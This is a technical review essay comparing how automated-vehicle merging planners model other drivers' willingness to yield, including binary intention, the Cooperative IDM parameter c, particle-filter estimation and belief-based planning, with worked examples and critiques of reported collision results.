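Driver B is the better choice if the merge needs 4 m, but only driver A is worth trying if it needs 6 m. A yielding probability of 0.5 describes driver A exactly, but no probability describes driver B. If any braking counts as yielding, driver B's probability is 1. If the model also predicts 9 m from a driver who yields, the automated vehicle will attempt the 6 m merge and end up 1.5 m short. If only hard braking counts as yielding, driver B's probability is 0, and the vehicle passes up a 4 m merge that would have worked.

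Watching driver B for longer doesn't solve this, because neither of the model's two descriptions fits this driver. Suppose the model predicts −2 m/s² for a driver who yields and 0 for one who doesn't, with a bell curve around each and iPCB's standard deviation of 0.8 m/s². Driver B's −1 m/s² is exactly halfway, so the probability of yielding stays at 0.5 however many readings arrive. If driver B brakes slightly harder, at 1.1 m/s², ten independent readings raise that probability to 0.96. The planner then predicts that driver B will open 9 m, but the driver will open only about 5 m.

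One reply is that the order of merging is binary, since one car has to go first. A two-valued intention works well for an automated vehicle in the main lane, whose controller only needs to determine whether to follow the ramp car and can then adjust the distance as it goes. It works less well for an automated vehicle on the ramp, because whether that vehicle can merge depends on how much room it needs. The same behavior by Driver B would count as yielding to a short car but not to a truck.

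A better reply is that averaging two distinct outcomes can produce a prediction that matches neither. A model that stores a single number for driver A would predict a 4.5 m gap, which driver A never opens, and a vehicle that relied on this for the 4 m merge would fail half the time. In his thesis, *Belief State Planning for Autonomous Driving*, Hubmann (2021) defends a two-valued "friendliness" on similar grounds, in a chapter on merging that first appeared as a 2018 conference paper. He argues that a discrete estimate is adequate because yielding and not yielding look very different, and because he assumes no measurement noise. His planner's traffic model builds in this difference by having a driver follow either the merging car or the car ahead.

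This is a good argument against a single average, but a graded model doesn't have to use one. Its belief can have two peaks for driver A, at 0 and 2 m/s², and one peak for driver B, at 1 m/s². The planner needs the whole belief, and the belief has to cover what drivers do. In *Continuous Behavioral Prediction in Lane-Change for Autonomous Driving Cars in Dynamic Environments*, Dong and Dolan (2018) predict a car's continuous path through a lane change. This removes the limit to two values, but a single predicted path has the same averaging problem whenever a driver could plausibly do either of two things.

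### Labels taken from the outcome

Lyu and colleagues label ramp drivers by who reached the merge point first, so the label partly depends on what the main-lane driver did. Suppose two ramp drivers both hold a steady 12 m/s, and the main-lane driver brakes for the first but speeds past the second. The first ramp driver is labeled "not yield" and the second "yield", although they drove identically. When an automated vehicle takes the main-lane driver's place, the model predicts the merging order that would follow if the vehicle drove like the recorded drivers.

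The speeds that Lyu and colleagues measured suggest that the label may have little to do with what the ramp driver is doing at a given moment. They fitted a mixture of two bell curves to the speeds in each group. For drivers who "yielded", the curves are centered at 5.4 and 13.3 m/s, with weights of 57% and 42%. For those who did not, the centers are 5.4 and 13.4 m/s, with weights of 56% and 43%. In both groups, the typical change from one reading to the next is close to zero. The researchers found a difference between about 5 and 11 m/s, where drivers who end up behind tend to be slower and more likely to decelerate, but the groups overlap so much that it is hard to tell them apart from a single reading. Who ends up ahead may depend largely on where the cars started, which studies of human drivers can test directly.

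These labels at least record an observable outcome, whereas a label such as "tried to yield" would depend on the analyst's judgment. Most of this objection would no longer apply if engineers called the variable "predicted order", though nobody should then treat it as a measure of courtesy.

Hubmann labels his lane-change data by whether the driver behind the gap yielded to the merging car. The driver yielded in 4,847 data points and did not in 1,691. His classifier predicts the label from the length of the gap, the cars' speeds and the merging car's position, and it is correct 84.3% of the time. Always guessing "yield" would be correct about 74% of the time if the test data have the same mix. The classifier therefore makes roughly 40% fewer errors than this guess would, which is useful, but it still misclassifies about one case in six.

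### An intention that never changes

Treating a driver's intention as fixed for half a second usually does little harm, but it causes trouble when the belief about that intention is already strong. Suppose the estimated probability of yielding is 0.999 when the driver decides not to yield, and each new observation is three times as likely if the driver does not intend to yield. With a fixed intention, it takes seven observations for the probability to fall below one half. If the model allows a 5% chance of a change of mind before each observation, it takes three observations.

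Allowing the intention to change also makes the belief more sensitive to errors. A single misleading observation lowers the probability from 0.999 to 0.86 in the model that allows for changes, but only to 0.997 in the fixed one. This trade-off is probably worthwhile near the end of a ramp. Both models still use two values, so the objection is to particular models rather than to the binary variable. Hubmann's planner has the same weakness as the fixed model, over a longer period, because it assumes that a driver's friendliness stays constant for the 10 s it looks ahead.

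### Acting on the likelier value

A controller that picks the likelier intention treats both possible mistakes as equally bad. For an automated vehicle in the main lane, they aren't. If it expects the ramp driver to yield and the driver doesn't, the cars may collide. If it makes the opposite mistake, it loses a few seconds. Let $C_1$ be the cost of wrongly expecting the driver to yield and $C_2$ the cost of wrongly expecting the driver not to. Assuming "yield" has an expected cost of $(1-P)\,C_1$, where $P$ is the probability of yielding, and assuming "not yield" has an expected cost of $P\,C_2$. The vehicle should therefore assume "yield" only if

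$$P > \frac{C_1}{C_1 + C_2}$$

If the first mistake is twenty times as bad as the second, the threshold should be about 0.95 instead of 0.5. Changing it takes no extra computing. But a threshold only chooses between two maneuvers, so it can't produce a third, such as easing off for a second to see what the driver does.

The usual defense of the simple rule is speed, but the 2017 model is fast because it avoids forward simulation. It has already calculated the probability by the time it discards it. At 0.08 ms per ramp car, the model is over a thousand times faster than the method that simulates possible behaviors forward. This speed is useful on a congested 100 m ramp, which Dong and colleagues point out can hold 10 to 20 cars. The slower method could then make only 0.5 to 1 update a second, while theirs could process 20 cars in 1.6 ms. But at the ten updates a second that Dong and colleagues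 allow themselves, 5 ms is available for each of 20 cars, about sixty times what the model uses.

Using two values for intention reduces the number of cases much more when a planner has to consider several drivers at once. Ten drivers with two possible intentions each give 1,024 combinations, compared with nearly ten million if each driver has five possible levels of cooperation.

### Forgetting old speeds

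Lyu and colleagues tried to make the intention more flexible while keeping the automated vehicle in the main lane and its two-way decision. They use a factor graph, which resembles the earlier graphical model except that its links can be any scoring function and not only probabilities that add up to one. The score for a candidate intention $I_{t+1}$ is

$$F = \underbrace{\prod_{i=1}^{n}\omega(i)\,P(V_i \mid V_{i-1}, I_{t+1})}_{\text{recent speeds}} \times \underbrace{\exp\left(-\frac{\lVert b(I_{t+1})-b(I_t)\rVert^2}{\sigma}\right)}_{\text{last intention}}$$

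where

- $V_i$ are the ramp car's recent speeds;
- $\omega(i)$ is a forgetting factor, which shrinks exponentially as a speed gets older;
- $b$ is a "blurring function", which maps the intention onto a number from 0 to 1;
- $\sigma$ sets how strongly the model resists a change of intention.

The forgetting factors in this product are the same for both intentions, so they would cancel out when the system compares the two. Lyu and colleagues write that they convert the product into a sum, and in a weighted sum recent speeds do count for more than older ones.

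The blurring function makes the estimate steadier. If it assigns 0.9 to "yield" and 0.1 to "not yield", and $\sigma$ is 1, switching from one to the other multiplies the score by 0.53. The recent speeds then have to favor the switch by a factor of about 1.9 before the estimate changes. *Social Behavior Estimation For Autonomous Vehicles*, an earlier poster by Lyu, Dong and Dolan on the same method, even calls the intention a continuous variable. But its value doesn't predict how hard a driver will brake. The system still picks the intention with the higher score, so driver B would be as much of a problem as before.

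The researchers also replaced the table of learned speed changes with the mixture of two bell curves, which fills in speeds that are rare in the training data. They tested each modification on 100 replayed merges per highway. The results table gives the percentage of merges that ended in a collision.

| Version | Interstate 80 | US-101 |
|---|---|---|
| Without factor graph or mixture | 23 | 20 |
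| With factor graph | 14 | 13 |
| With factor graph and mixture | 7 | 6 |

Both changes seem to help, though it's unclear how much of the gain comes from the factor graph. On the poster, the Interstate 80 figures for the same period and number of merges are 23%, 19% and 9%, so forgetting old speeds accounts for 4 percentage points there instead of 9.

These tests also started from a weak version, the 2017 model with a single bell curve. In the full test, the factor graph had a collision rate of 7.3% on US-101 and 7.0% on Interstate 80, compared with 8.7% and 7.6% for the ordinary 2017 model, a difference of at most about three crashes per highway. The factor graph's clearest benefit is that it works better with a long history. Its collision rate kept falling until the window reached 4.5 s and rose only beyond 6.4 s, whereas the 2018 model did best with about two seconds.

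The smoothed 2018 model, which has a plain binary intention, had reported collision rates of 3.6% on US-101 and 5.3% on Interstate 80, both lower than the factor graph's, but Lyu and colleagues leave it out of their comparison. The tests are similar, since both papers divide the recordings into training and test data in the same way. But Dong and colleagues list 806 pairs of cars and Lyu and colleagues 647, and the vehicles use different low-level speed controllers. Yet both papers give identical collision rates, to the last decimal, for the five older methods. That would be surprising if Lyu and colleagues had rerun those methods on a different set of pairs, so they probably carried the old figures over.

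The gap between 7.3% and 3.6% therefore can't show which model is better, and there is no evidence that treating intention as continuous improves on a binary model with well-measured speeds. Better measurement may have mattered more than a richer model of intention.

### Letting the data choose the number of states

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Uncovering Interpretable Internal States of Merging Tasks at Highway On-Ramps*, inferred the hidden states from data instead of defining them in advance. They fitted a hidden Markov model to 789 merges from the Chinese highway entrance in the INTERACTION recording. The model assumes that the situation is always in one of several hidden states, each with its own typical speeds and distances and its own chances of changing to another. The researchers tried models with 1 to 20 states, and three states scored best on a measure that rewards a good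 fit and penalizes extra parameters.

The model predicted the ramp car's sideways speed with about 69% less squared error than always guessing the average, compared with 49% less for a version that ignored the order of events. So it captures something real about merging, but its states are stages of a merge, and the extra one is not a halfway point between yielding and not yielding. The ramp car slows to roughly 1.4 to 2.8 m/s, then speeds up again while staying slower than the car in front, and the car behind leaves it more room. Wang and colleagues also used only merges they had classed as courteous, which gave the model little chance to learn a state for a driver who refuses to make room. Their result is much stronger evidence against treating intention as fixed than against giving it only two values.

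### Planning with the probability

Other researchers let the planner use the probability itself. In *Interactive Decision Making for Autonomous Vehicles in Dense Traffic*, Isele (2019) considers an automated vehicle that has to merge into gaps shorter than itself. The planner estimates the chance of success at each gap from the driver's willingness to yield, the distance to the gap and the gap's length, then searches through sequences of attempts. Suppose a distant gap offers a 0.7 chance and no further chances if it fails, while a nearby gap offers a 0.5 chance and leaves two more 0.5 chances if it fails. Trying the nearby gap first is better, because the chance that at least one of the three attempts works is 0.875. A controller that acted only on drivers "more likely than not" to yield would not try the nearby gap.

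Isele updates the estimate of willingness with a running average:

$$P_t = \alpha P_{t-1} + (1-\alpha)\,o_t$$

where $o_t$ records whether the driver appears to be yielding, and $\alpha$ sets how slowly the estimate changes. If $\alpha$ is 0.8 and the estimate starts at 0.5, two signs of yielding raise it to 0.68, and one sign of the opposite lowers it to 0.54. This isn't Bayes' rule, but old evidence fades and the estimate never gets stuck at certainty.

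Safety doesn't depend on the estimate. The planner simulates the driver braking and the driver keeping going, and it rejects any move that would leave the vehicle no way out if the driver keeps going, even if that is unlikely. This approach is sensible, but it protects the vehicle only from responses that the planner has considered. Isele's simulated drivers can also speed up to block the merge, which the planner doesn't predict.

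In the densest traffic, where the gaps averaged 2.4 m and the cars were 4.8 m long, looking two attempts ahead instead of one cut the average merge time from 15.2 s to 14.4 s. Looking three ahead made no further difference. The whole decision, including the use of the probability, takes about a tenth of a second.

Hubmann's planner also accounts for information the vehicle will gain. The automated vehicle is trying to change lanes in congested traffic, and the planner treats each driver in the next lane as either friendly or not. A friendly driver yields only if the classifier described above also rates yielding as likely enough, given the gap and the positions and speeds of the cars. The effect of this two-valued disposition therefore depends on continuous quantities.

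The planner simulates many possible futures, including what the vehicle would observe in each, and produces a plan with branches. In one example, the vehicle moves towards a gap, and its observations should show within a second whether the driver behind the gap is cooperating. It then merges in front of that driver or behind. Hubmann compares this with a planner that starts from the same belief but doesn't account for future observations. That planner immediately chooses to merge behind the driver.

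In a longer simulation, the vehicle spent about four seconds approaching one gap. The driver behind that gap didn't brake, so the vehicle dropped back to the next one. The driver there braked, and the vehicle changed lanes after 11 seconds. These examples show how the method works but are too few to show how often it fails.

In *POMDP-Based Trajectory Planning for On-Ramp Highway Merging*, Kollarčík and Hanzálek (2024) use the same search algorithm for an automated vehicle on a ramp. They describe each of the other cars by its lane, position and speed, with no variable for friendliness. Their vehicle merged without collisions in three scenarios based on German highway recordings, so at least some merges are possible without estimating how friendly other drivers are.

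*Decision Making for Autonomous Driving in Interactive Merge Scenarios via Learning-based Prediction* (Arbabi, Tavernini and colleagues, 2023) replaces the two-valued intention with several graded traits, such as a driver's desired speed, preferred following distance and attention to the ramp car. A neural network trained on simulated traffic uses observations of each main-lane car to estimate a probability distribution over these traits. The planner samples possible drivers from this distribution, predicts how the traffic would develop with each of them, and chooses between merging, giving way and adjusting how assertively the vehicle drives.

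The researchers tested several planners on the same 100 simulated merges. The planner that assumed every driver was average had the most safety violations. Beyond a certain point, more searching made its decisions worse, probably because it was planning in more detail around a wrong prediction. Another planner, which allowed for different kinds of drivers but never learned from watching them, was safer but slow to merge. The planner with the learned belief had no violations and merged almost as fast as one with perfect foresight. A simple rule-based vehicle also had no violations but took the longest to merge.

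This is good evidence that a vehicle should allow for differences between drivers and learn about them as it goes. It is weaker evidence for a continuous scale, because none of the competing planners sorted drivers into two types. A planner that distinguished only timid from aggressive drivers might have achieved much of the same gain.

Arbabi and colleagues also tested a planner that updates its belief but assumes that all uncertainty will vanish after its next move. This planner does not act to find out how a driver will react, yet it did nearly as well as the full method. Probing other drivers may therefore add little in an ordinary merge, although it is a large part of the appeal of Hubmann's branching plans.

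In a separate test, the researchers switched a driver from normal to aggressive after 3 s. The driver accelerated and closed the gap, so the automated vehicle abandoned the merge and had to brake to a stop near the end of the merging zone to let the car pass. The method is currently far too slow for a real car. Arbabi and colleagues report about 200 ms for each round of the search and use 150 rounds per decision, so each decision takes about 30 s, while the vehicle may need one every second.

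## Cooperation as a number between zero and one

Arbabi and colleagues describe each driver by several graded traits. Bouton and colleagues, whose automated vehicle is on the ramp, use only the main-lane driver's cooperation level $c$. Several later studies reuse their Cooperative Intelligent Driver Model (C-IDM), including the study by Arbabi and colleagues, who use it in their simulator.

Let $t_r$ be the ramp car's time to merge point and $t_m$ the main-lane car's, both at constant speed. The main-lane driver yields if

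$$t_r < c\,t_m$$

When this holds, the driver treats the ramp car, projected onto the main lane, as the car ahead, and the IDM sets the braking. Otherwise the driver follows the actual car ahead and ignores the ramp car until it passes the merge point.

In the merge described at the start, the ramp car is 3.0 s from the merge point and the main-lane car 3.5 s. The main-lane driver therefore yields only if $c$ is above 3.0/3.5, or about 0.857. A driver with $c$ = 0.86 brakes as hard as one with $c$ = 1, and a driver with $c$ = 0.85 doesn't react. Bouton and colleagues draw $c$ uniformly between 0 and 1, so about one driver in seven would yield at this moment.

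The value of $c$ sets how far ahead the ramp car has to be before the driver makes room, not how hard the driver brakes. A driver with $c$ = 0.5 waits until the ramp car needs less than half as long as the main-lane car to reach the merge point. Although $c$ is continuous, the driver still either makes room or doesn't. The model therefore describes a driver who always brakes gently and opens a small gap no better than a model with two intentions does.

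A planner can use $c$ to calculate how much the ramp car needs to speed up for a driver to yield, which it can't do from "not yield" alone. If the ramp car were travelling at 22 m/s instead of 20, its time to the merge point would be 2.7 s and the ratio of the two times would be 0.78. Drivers with $c$ between 0.78 and 0.857 would then yield too.

The rule has some odd consequences. Even a driver with $c$ = 1 never yields when the main-lane car would arrive first. No value of $c$ produces the clearest example of courtesy, a driver who could easily go ahead but slows to let the ramp car in. The margin that a driver demands also shrinks on the way to the merge point. With $c$ = 0.8, a driver 10 s away requires the ramp car to be 2 s ahead, but a driver 2 s away requires only 0.4 s.

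A stopped ramp car would never reach the merge point at its current speed, so its time to merge point is infinite and no driver yields to it. It has to creep forward to get any response. This may partly explain why the vehicle that Bouton and colleagues trained in dense traffic from the beginning learned to stand still, since once it stopped, it had no chance of seeing a driver cooperate.

Bouton and colleagues value the model for the range of behavior that a single number can produce, though they write that it may not represent human drivers precisely.

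### What a driver's braking shows about $c$

The automated vehicle has to infer $c$ from whether the main-lane driver brakes. If the ratio $t_r/t_m$ is 0.857, $c$ is above 0.857 if the driver yields and 0.857 or lower otherwise. One observation therefore gives only a range for $c$, which can narrow only if the ratio changes.

The ratio changes even if both cars keep their speed, because the ramp car's half-second lead becomes a larger share of the remaining time. Suppose the automated vehicle checks the main-lane car every half second and at one check sees it start to brake. If the driver follows the C-IDM and nothing else affects the braking, the vehicle can conclude the following.

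| Time since the start | $t_r$ | $t_m$ | Ratio | If braking starts now, $c$ is between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 3.0 s | 3.5 s | 0.857 | 0.857 and 1 |
| 0.5 s | 2.5 s | 3.0 s | 0.833 | 0.833 and 0.857 |
| 1.0 s | 2.0 s | 2.5 s | 0.800 | 0.800 and 0.833 |
| 1.5 s | 1.5 s | 2.0 s | 0.750 | 0.750 and 0.800 |
| 2.0 s | 1.0 s | 1.5 s | 0.667 | 0.667 and 0.750 |
| 2.5 s | 0.5 s | 1.0 s | 0.500 | 0.500 and 0.667 |
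| 3.0 s | 0 s | 0.5 s | 0 | 0 and 0.500 |

In this merge, every driver eventually brakes for the ramp car, and $c$ determines when. The moment of braking gives a good estimate of $c$ for some drivers, such as those with $c$ around 0.8, but a poor one for the least cooperative drivers. Drivers with $c$ = 0.5 and $c$ = 0.1 start to brake less than half a second apart, and ordinary variation in reaction time could hide that difference.

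The cooperation of a driver who brakes from the start is also hard to estimate precisely. As the driver slows, $t_m$ grows and the ratio falls further, so the driver keeps yielding and the range stays at 0.857 to 1. The automated vehicle could learn more by slowing down to see whether the driver stops yielding, but it already has its gap, so it has no reason to. When a driver isn't yielding, the automated vehicle can speed up both to test the driver and to get ahead. Arbabi and colleagues similarly note that an automated vehicle can speed up as it approaches the merging zone to provoke a reaction, because a normal driver will probably yield and an aggressive one won't be affected.

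All these ranges are less certain in real traffic, because drivers also brake for the car ahead, for a bend or for no visible reason. *SocialTraj* (2025), for example, estimates drivers' social value orientation in a recorded lane change on Interstate 80. One driver keeps to about 7 m/s while another car moves over, and is rated strongly altruistic, but someone stuck in slow traffic would drive in much the same way.

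In *An Evolutionary Game-Theoretic Merging Decision-Making Considering Social Acceptance for Autonomous Driving*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2025) put the automated vehicle on the ramp and give each main-lane driver a "driving style" between 0 and 1. A higher value means the driver cares more about saving time and less about comfort. The vehicle keeps a range of possible values for each driver. It starts with the whole range and uses the midpoint, 0.5, as its estimate. It then calculates whether a driver with that style should yield or accelerate, and compares the result with what the driver does.

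Suppose the vehicle calculates that any driver with a style below 0.6 would yield, but the driver speeds up. The vehicle then raises the lower end of the range to 0.6, and its estimate becomes 0.8. If it predicts that a driver will accelerate and the driver doesn't, it lowers the upper end in the same way. The range doesn't change when the driver does as predicted.

In one simulated merge, the automated vehicle sped up at about 2 s, and the driver behind the gap accelerated half a second later to keep it out. The vehicle revised its estimate and instead merged in front of the next driver, who was more conservative. Liu and colleagues report no collisions in 100 runs of this scenario, compared with collision rates of 0%, 1% and 6% for three other game-based planners.

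The method is easy to follow, but it has no allowance for error. If the vehicle misreads a small change in speed even once, it may permanently exclude the true value from the range. The estimates are also hard to check, because the simulated drivers have no true driving-style value between 0 and 1 to compare them with. The drivers follow the IDM, and the "aggressive" ones simply keep a shorter time headway. The vehicle did tell the two groups apart, which is useful.

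### A belief that tests only 0 and 1

Although $c$ can take any value in their simulator, Bouton and colleagues have the automated vehicle consider only two. It keeps a probability $\theta$ that a driver has $c$ = 1 and assigns the rest to $c$ = 0. After each half-second step, it calculates where the main-lane car should be under each hypothesis and applies Bayes' rule:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \frac{L_1\,\theta}{L_1\,\theta + L_0\,(1-\theta)}$$

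Here $L_1$ is the likelihood of the car's observed position and speed if $c$ = 1, and $L_0$ is the likelihood if $c$ = 0. Both likelihoods are bell curves with standard deviations of 1 m for position and 1 m/s for speed. The simulator has no sensor noise, so the researchers add this uncertainty to keep a single observation from settling the question.

To see how fast the belief changes, suppose a cooperative driver would brake at 2 m/s² and an uncooperative one would keep a steady speed. After half a second, the two predictions differ by 1 m/s in speed and 0.25 m in position. If the car brakes exactly as a cooperative driver would, $L_1$ is about 1.7 times $L_0$, and $\theta$ rises from 0.5 to 0.63. After three such steps, it is about 0.83. If the main-lane car would reach the merge point first, both hypotheses predict the same motion, so $\theta$ doesn't change.

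In the table above, a driver with $c$ = 0.5 behaves like one with $c$ = 0 for about two and a half seconds and like one with $c$ = 1 after that, so $\theta$ falls and then rises. $\theta$ is probably best read as the chance that the driver is yielding at the moment, rather than as an estimate of a lasting trait.

Bouton and colleagues feed this belief to a vehicle trained by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with rewards. The vehicle receives a reward of 1 for getting 50 m past the merge point and a penalty of 1 for a collision. Each half second of delay multiplies the reward by 0.95, so a merge that takes 10 s is worth about 0.36 and one that takes 20 s about 0.13. There is no penalty for making a main-lane driver brake, so the vehicle learns to find cooperative drivers and merge in front of them regardless of how that affects them.

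The researchers trained three versions. The first received only the positions and speeds of the nearest cars, the second also received the belief, and the third received the true value of $c$. They tested each in 1,000 dense traffic scenarios, with 10 to 14 cars on a 150 m main lane.

| What the vehicle knows about cooperation | Collisions |
|---|---|
| Nothing | About 2% |
| The two-valued belief | About 0.6% |
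| The true value of $c$ | About 0.6% |

The belief seems to have prevented about 14 crashes in 1,000, more than the random choice of scenarios would explain. Some of this reduction could still be due to chance in training, since two networks trained on the same task can perform differently.

The comparison between the belief and the true value is more relevant to the choice between discrete and continuous models. If the vehicle needed a precise value of $c$, the version given the true value should have crashed less often than the version limited to 0 and 1. It didn't, although with around six crashes each, the test could have missed a small advantage. A likely reason is that a driver in the C-IDM switches between following the ramp car and ignoring it, and a two-valued belief is enough to track which one the driver is doing.

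The version without cooperation information did nearly as well as the others, so Bouton and colleagues suggest that it may have learned to infer cooperation internally. It could do so only in part, because it has no memory and doesn't receive the other cars' accelerations. It can't detect that a driver has just begun to slow. At most, it can recognize a gap that has already started to open.

The researchers also tested planners that search through simulated futures instead of learning in advance. Three of them assumed a fixed value of $c$ for every driver. The planner that assumed $c$ = 1 drove the most aggressively and merged fastest, because it predicted that everyone would make room. The planner that assumed $c$ = 0 predicted that no one would react, and it was the least aggressive and the slowest. The planner that assumed $c$ = 0.5 fell between the two.

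All three crashed in well over 1% of scenarios, even the pessimistic planner, which expected no cooperation. When that planner aims for the space behind a car it expects to drive on, a driver who brakes to let it in ends up in that space. A fourth planner, which knew the true value of $c$ for each driver, had no collisions in 1,000 scenarios but timed out fairly often. Bouton and colleagues attribute the timeouts to the half second it had for each decision. They didn't test a planner that searches using a belief about $c$, so their results don't show how much of this safety a vehicle could get by estimating $c$.

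### Estimating $c$ with a particle filter

Kruse and colleagues combine a searching planner with a belief that covers the whole range of $c$. They use a particle filter, which represents a probability distribution with many guesses, or particles, that are packed more densely where the probability is higher.

Each particle is one possible value of $c$ for the main-lane driver behind the gap. The filter starts with particles spread evenly from 0 to 1 and repeats the following steps as the cars approach the merge point:

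1. For each particle, check whether a driver with that value of $c$ would yield, and use the IDM to predict the car's next position.
2. Compare the prediction with the position that the automated vehicle observes, and give the particle a weight according to how well they agree.
3. Shift each particle at random by −0.05, 0 or +0.05, keeping it between 0 and 1.
4. Draw a new collection from the old one, choosing particles in proportion to their weights, so that good guesses multiply and bad ones disappear.

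In the merge with a ratio of 0.857, about 14 of 100 particles are above the threshold and predict braking, while the other 86 predict none. If the driver brakes, and each observation is five times as likely for a driver who yields as for one who doesn't, about 45 particles are above the threshold after one observation, 80 after two and 95 after three, ignoring the random shifts.

The filter has then identified the driver as cooperative, but it can't determine how cooperative, because all the particles between 0.857 and 1 make the same prediction and receive the same weight. Their average stays near 0.93 whether the driver's real value is 0.86 or 1. Within that range, the shape of the belief depends on the starting assumption and the random shifts, not on what the driver did. Kruse and colleagues explain that their estimates don't converge exactly to the true value because a range of cooperation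 levels produces the same behavior.

The random shifts are still useful because without them the filter would soon be left with copies of a few early guesses. They also let the estimate follow a driver whose $c$ changes, although Kruse and colleagues assume that $c$ stays constant during the merge and leave such drivers to future work.

They tested the method on a conflict in which the automated vehicle and the main-lane car would reach the merge point together, and ran 500 trials for each driving strategy. The main-lane driver had $c$ = 1 in half the trials and $c$ = 0 in the other half. They counted how often the merge led to hard braking, an uncomfortably abrupt deceleration to prevent a collision. The last strategy in the table uses a version of the IDM with random variation and ignores the other driver's cooperation.

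| Strategy of the automated vehicle | Hard braking, cooperative driver | Hard braking, uncooperative driver |
|---|---|---|
| Estimates $c$ | 0% | 0% |
| Always assumes $c$ = 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Always assumes $c$ = 1 | 0.4% | 65.2% |
| IDM with random variation | 4.0% | 100% |

Wrongly assuming full cooperation is dangerous, as it led to hard braking in 163 of 250 trials. *Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions* (2026) reports the same kind of mistake in a method it compared with its own. In 20 simulated merges from a ramp, that method overestimated the other driver's cooperation and collided in two, while the paper's own method had no collisions. Twenty runs are too few to give a reliable collision rate.

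The trials are much weaker evidence that estimating $c$ helps. A vehicle that always assumed $c$ = 0 did just as well on hard braking as one that estimated $c$. It also merged sooner when the driver was cooperative, because it accelerated into the space ahead of the main-lane car instead of waiting for the driver to slow. The pessimistic planner in Bouton and colleagues' test could rarely do that because the traffic was too dense. Estimating cooperation is probably most valuable where the vehicle can't get ahead of the main-lane car.

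The trials also do not show that intermediate values help. Every simulated driver had a cooperation level of exactly 0 or 1, so a belief limited to those two values would always have included the correct one. To show an advantage for the continuous belief, the researchers would have needed drivers with values such as 0.4 and 0.8, a changing ratio of arrival times, and a planner with a two-valued belief for comparison. Neither they nor Bouton and colleagues made that comparison.

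### Learning about cooperation from other habits

An automated vehicle has only a few seconds to learn about $c$ from a driver's response to the ramp car, but it may be able to watch the driver's following distance and speed for longer. These longer observations help only if following distance and speed correlate with cooperation.

Sunberg and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Improving Automated Driving through Planning with Human Internal States*, studied this question for lane changes. Their simulated automated vehicle has to cross from the rightmost to the leftmost lane of a four-lane freeway within 1,000 m. Each other driver has eight hidden traits, including desired speed, preferred time gap and politeness towards cars changing lanes. The researchers ran 5,000 simulations for each planner and setting, and counted a run as unsafe if any car braked harder than 4 m/s² or slowed below 15 m/s.

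A planner that assumed every driver was average usually reached its lane but caused many unsafe situations. Another planner allowed for differences between drivers but treated each driver's traits as a new random draw at every step, so it could not learn them. It could be very safe, but it reached the lane in at most 80% of runs. The best planner kept a belief about each driver and used it to plan. Compared with the other two, it typically halved the rate of unsafe situations or raised the success rate by half.

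How much detail the vehicle needed about other drivers depended on how their traits were related. When the traits were perfectly correlated, a single "aggressiveness" number described a driver completely. A planner that used only the average estimate of this number did almost as well as one given complete information about the other drivers. When the traits were independent, planning with the whole belief was clearly better than planning with only the average, but even the best planner fell well short of one with complete information.

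Arbabi and colleagues use the C-IDM in their simulator but set $c$ to 1 minus the driver's aggressiveness. Aggressiveness also governs how fast and how close to the next car the driver likes to travel. Even before the ramp car has any effect on a tailgater, their vehicle can therefore learn that the tailgater is unlikely to yield. If these traits were independent, it would have to wait for the driver's response at the merge. It seems plausible that real tailgaters yield less often, but the simulation assumes this and so can't test it.

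Sunberg and Kochenderfer also tested the planner with incorrect assumptions about how much drivers vary. It did worse when real drivers varied more than assumed, but lost little or nothing when they varied less. For a model like the C-IDM, this suggests starting with a belief that covers all values of $c$, even if most drivers turn out to be somewhere in the middle.

### Recorded drivers and gentler reactions

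All these experiments use simulated drivers, and the drivers in the C-IDM results follow the same rule that the estimator or planner assumes. *Twenty-Five Years of the Intelligent Driver Model* (2025), a review of IDM research, makes the broader criticism that studies of cooperative merging mostly use IDM-type models as background traffic, without a rigorous basis in how people behave.

In *A Hybrid Rule-Based and Data-Driven Approach to Driver Modeling through Particle Filtering*, Bhattacharyya, Jung and colleagues (2021) fitted the C-IDM to 15 real merging scenes from the INTERACTION recording, with 87 vehicles. They used a particle filter to estimate each driver's parameters from the recorded path. These included $c$, the usual IDM parameters and a measure of how randomly the driver accelerates. The researchers then pooled the estimates, drew new drivers from the pool and simulated the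 scenes again.

(As printed, their version of the rule has the two arrival times the wrong way round, so that a driver would yield only when well ahead of the merging car. Their description of $c$ is the same as Bouton and colleagues', so this is probably a misprint.)

The fitted drivers followed the recorded paths more closely than drivers with standard IDM values, and they didn't collide. In a simulation where every driver had $c$ = 1, there were no collisions either, but speeds dropped towards zero because everyone was making room for someone else. The recorded traffic kept moving, so real drivers evidently don't cooperate that much.

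Bhattacharyya and colleagues also showed 21 people videos of real and simulated merging and asked which was which. The participants were right about 56% of the time, which is hard to distinguish from guessing. This is good evidence that the simulated traffic looks realistic, but weaker evidence that $c$ captures how people yield, because the researchers fitted the other parameters at the same time, and a better choice of desired speed alone could account for much of the improvement. They also seem to have measured the fit on the same scenes they used for fitting.

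A bigger question is whether real drivers switch between ignoring the ramp car and following it. In *MR-IDM*, Holley, D'sa and colleagues (2023) looked more closely at how main-lane drivers react. An expert driver merged more than 2,400 times at 16 American on-ramps in a minivan fitted with laser scanners and cameras, and they analyzed 401 of these merges. They found that the ordinary IDM did not match the main-lane drivers' reactions well, so they tried several modifications.

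One of these replaces the switch with a blend. Holley and colleagues calculate the IDM's braking term, $(s^*/s)^2$, for both the ramp car and the car ahead and mix the two:

$$\left(\frac{s^*}{s}\right)^2 \;\rightarrow\; r\left(\frac{s^*_{\text{ramp}}}{s_{\text{ramp}}}\right)^2 + (1-r)\left(\frac{s^*_{\text{ahead}}}{s_{\text{ahead}}}\right)^2$$

The weight $r$ rises from 0 to 1 as the ramp driver's reason to move over gets stronger, for instance as the lane runs out. At $r$ = 0 the main-lane driver follows only the car ahead, and at $r$ = 1 only the ramp car.

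In the running example, the IDM made the driver brake at an impossible 12 m/s² for the projected ramp car. If no other car is close ahead, a weight of 0.1 reduces this to about 0.75 m/s², and a weight of 0.2 to about 2 m/s². The blend can therefore represent a driver who eases off slightly, which the C-IDM can't. Holley and colleagues' final model, the MR-IDM, doesn't use a weight. It calculates the braking needed for each of the two cars, using an adjusted distance that depends on the angle at which the driver sees the car, and applies the stronger of the two. They report that this model came closest to the recorded behavior.

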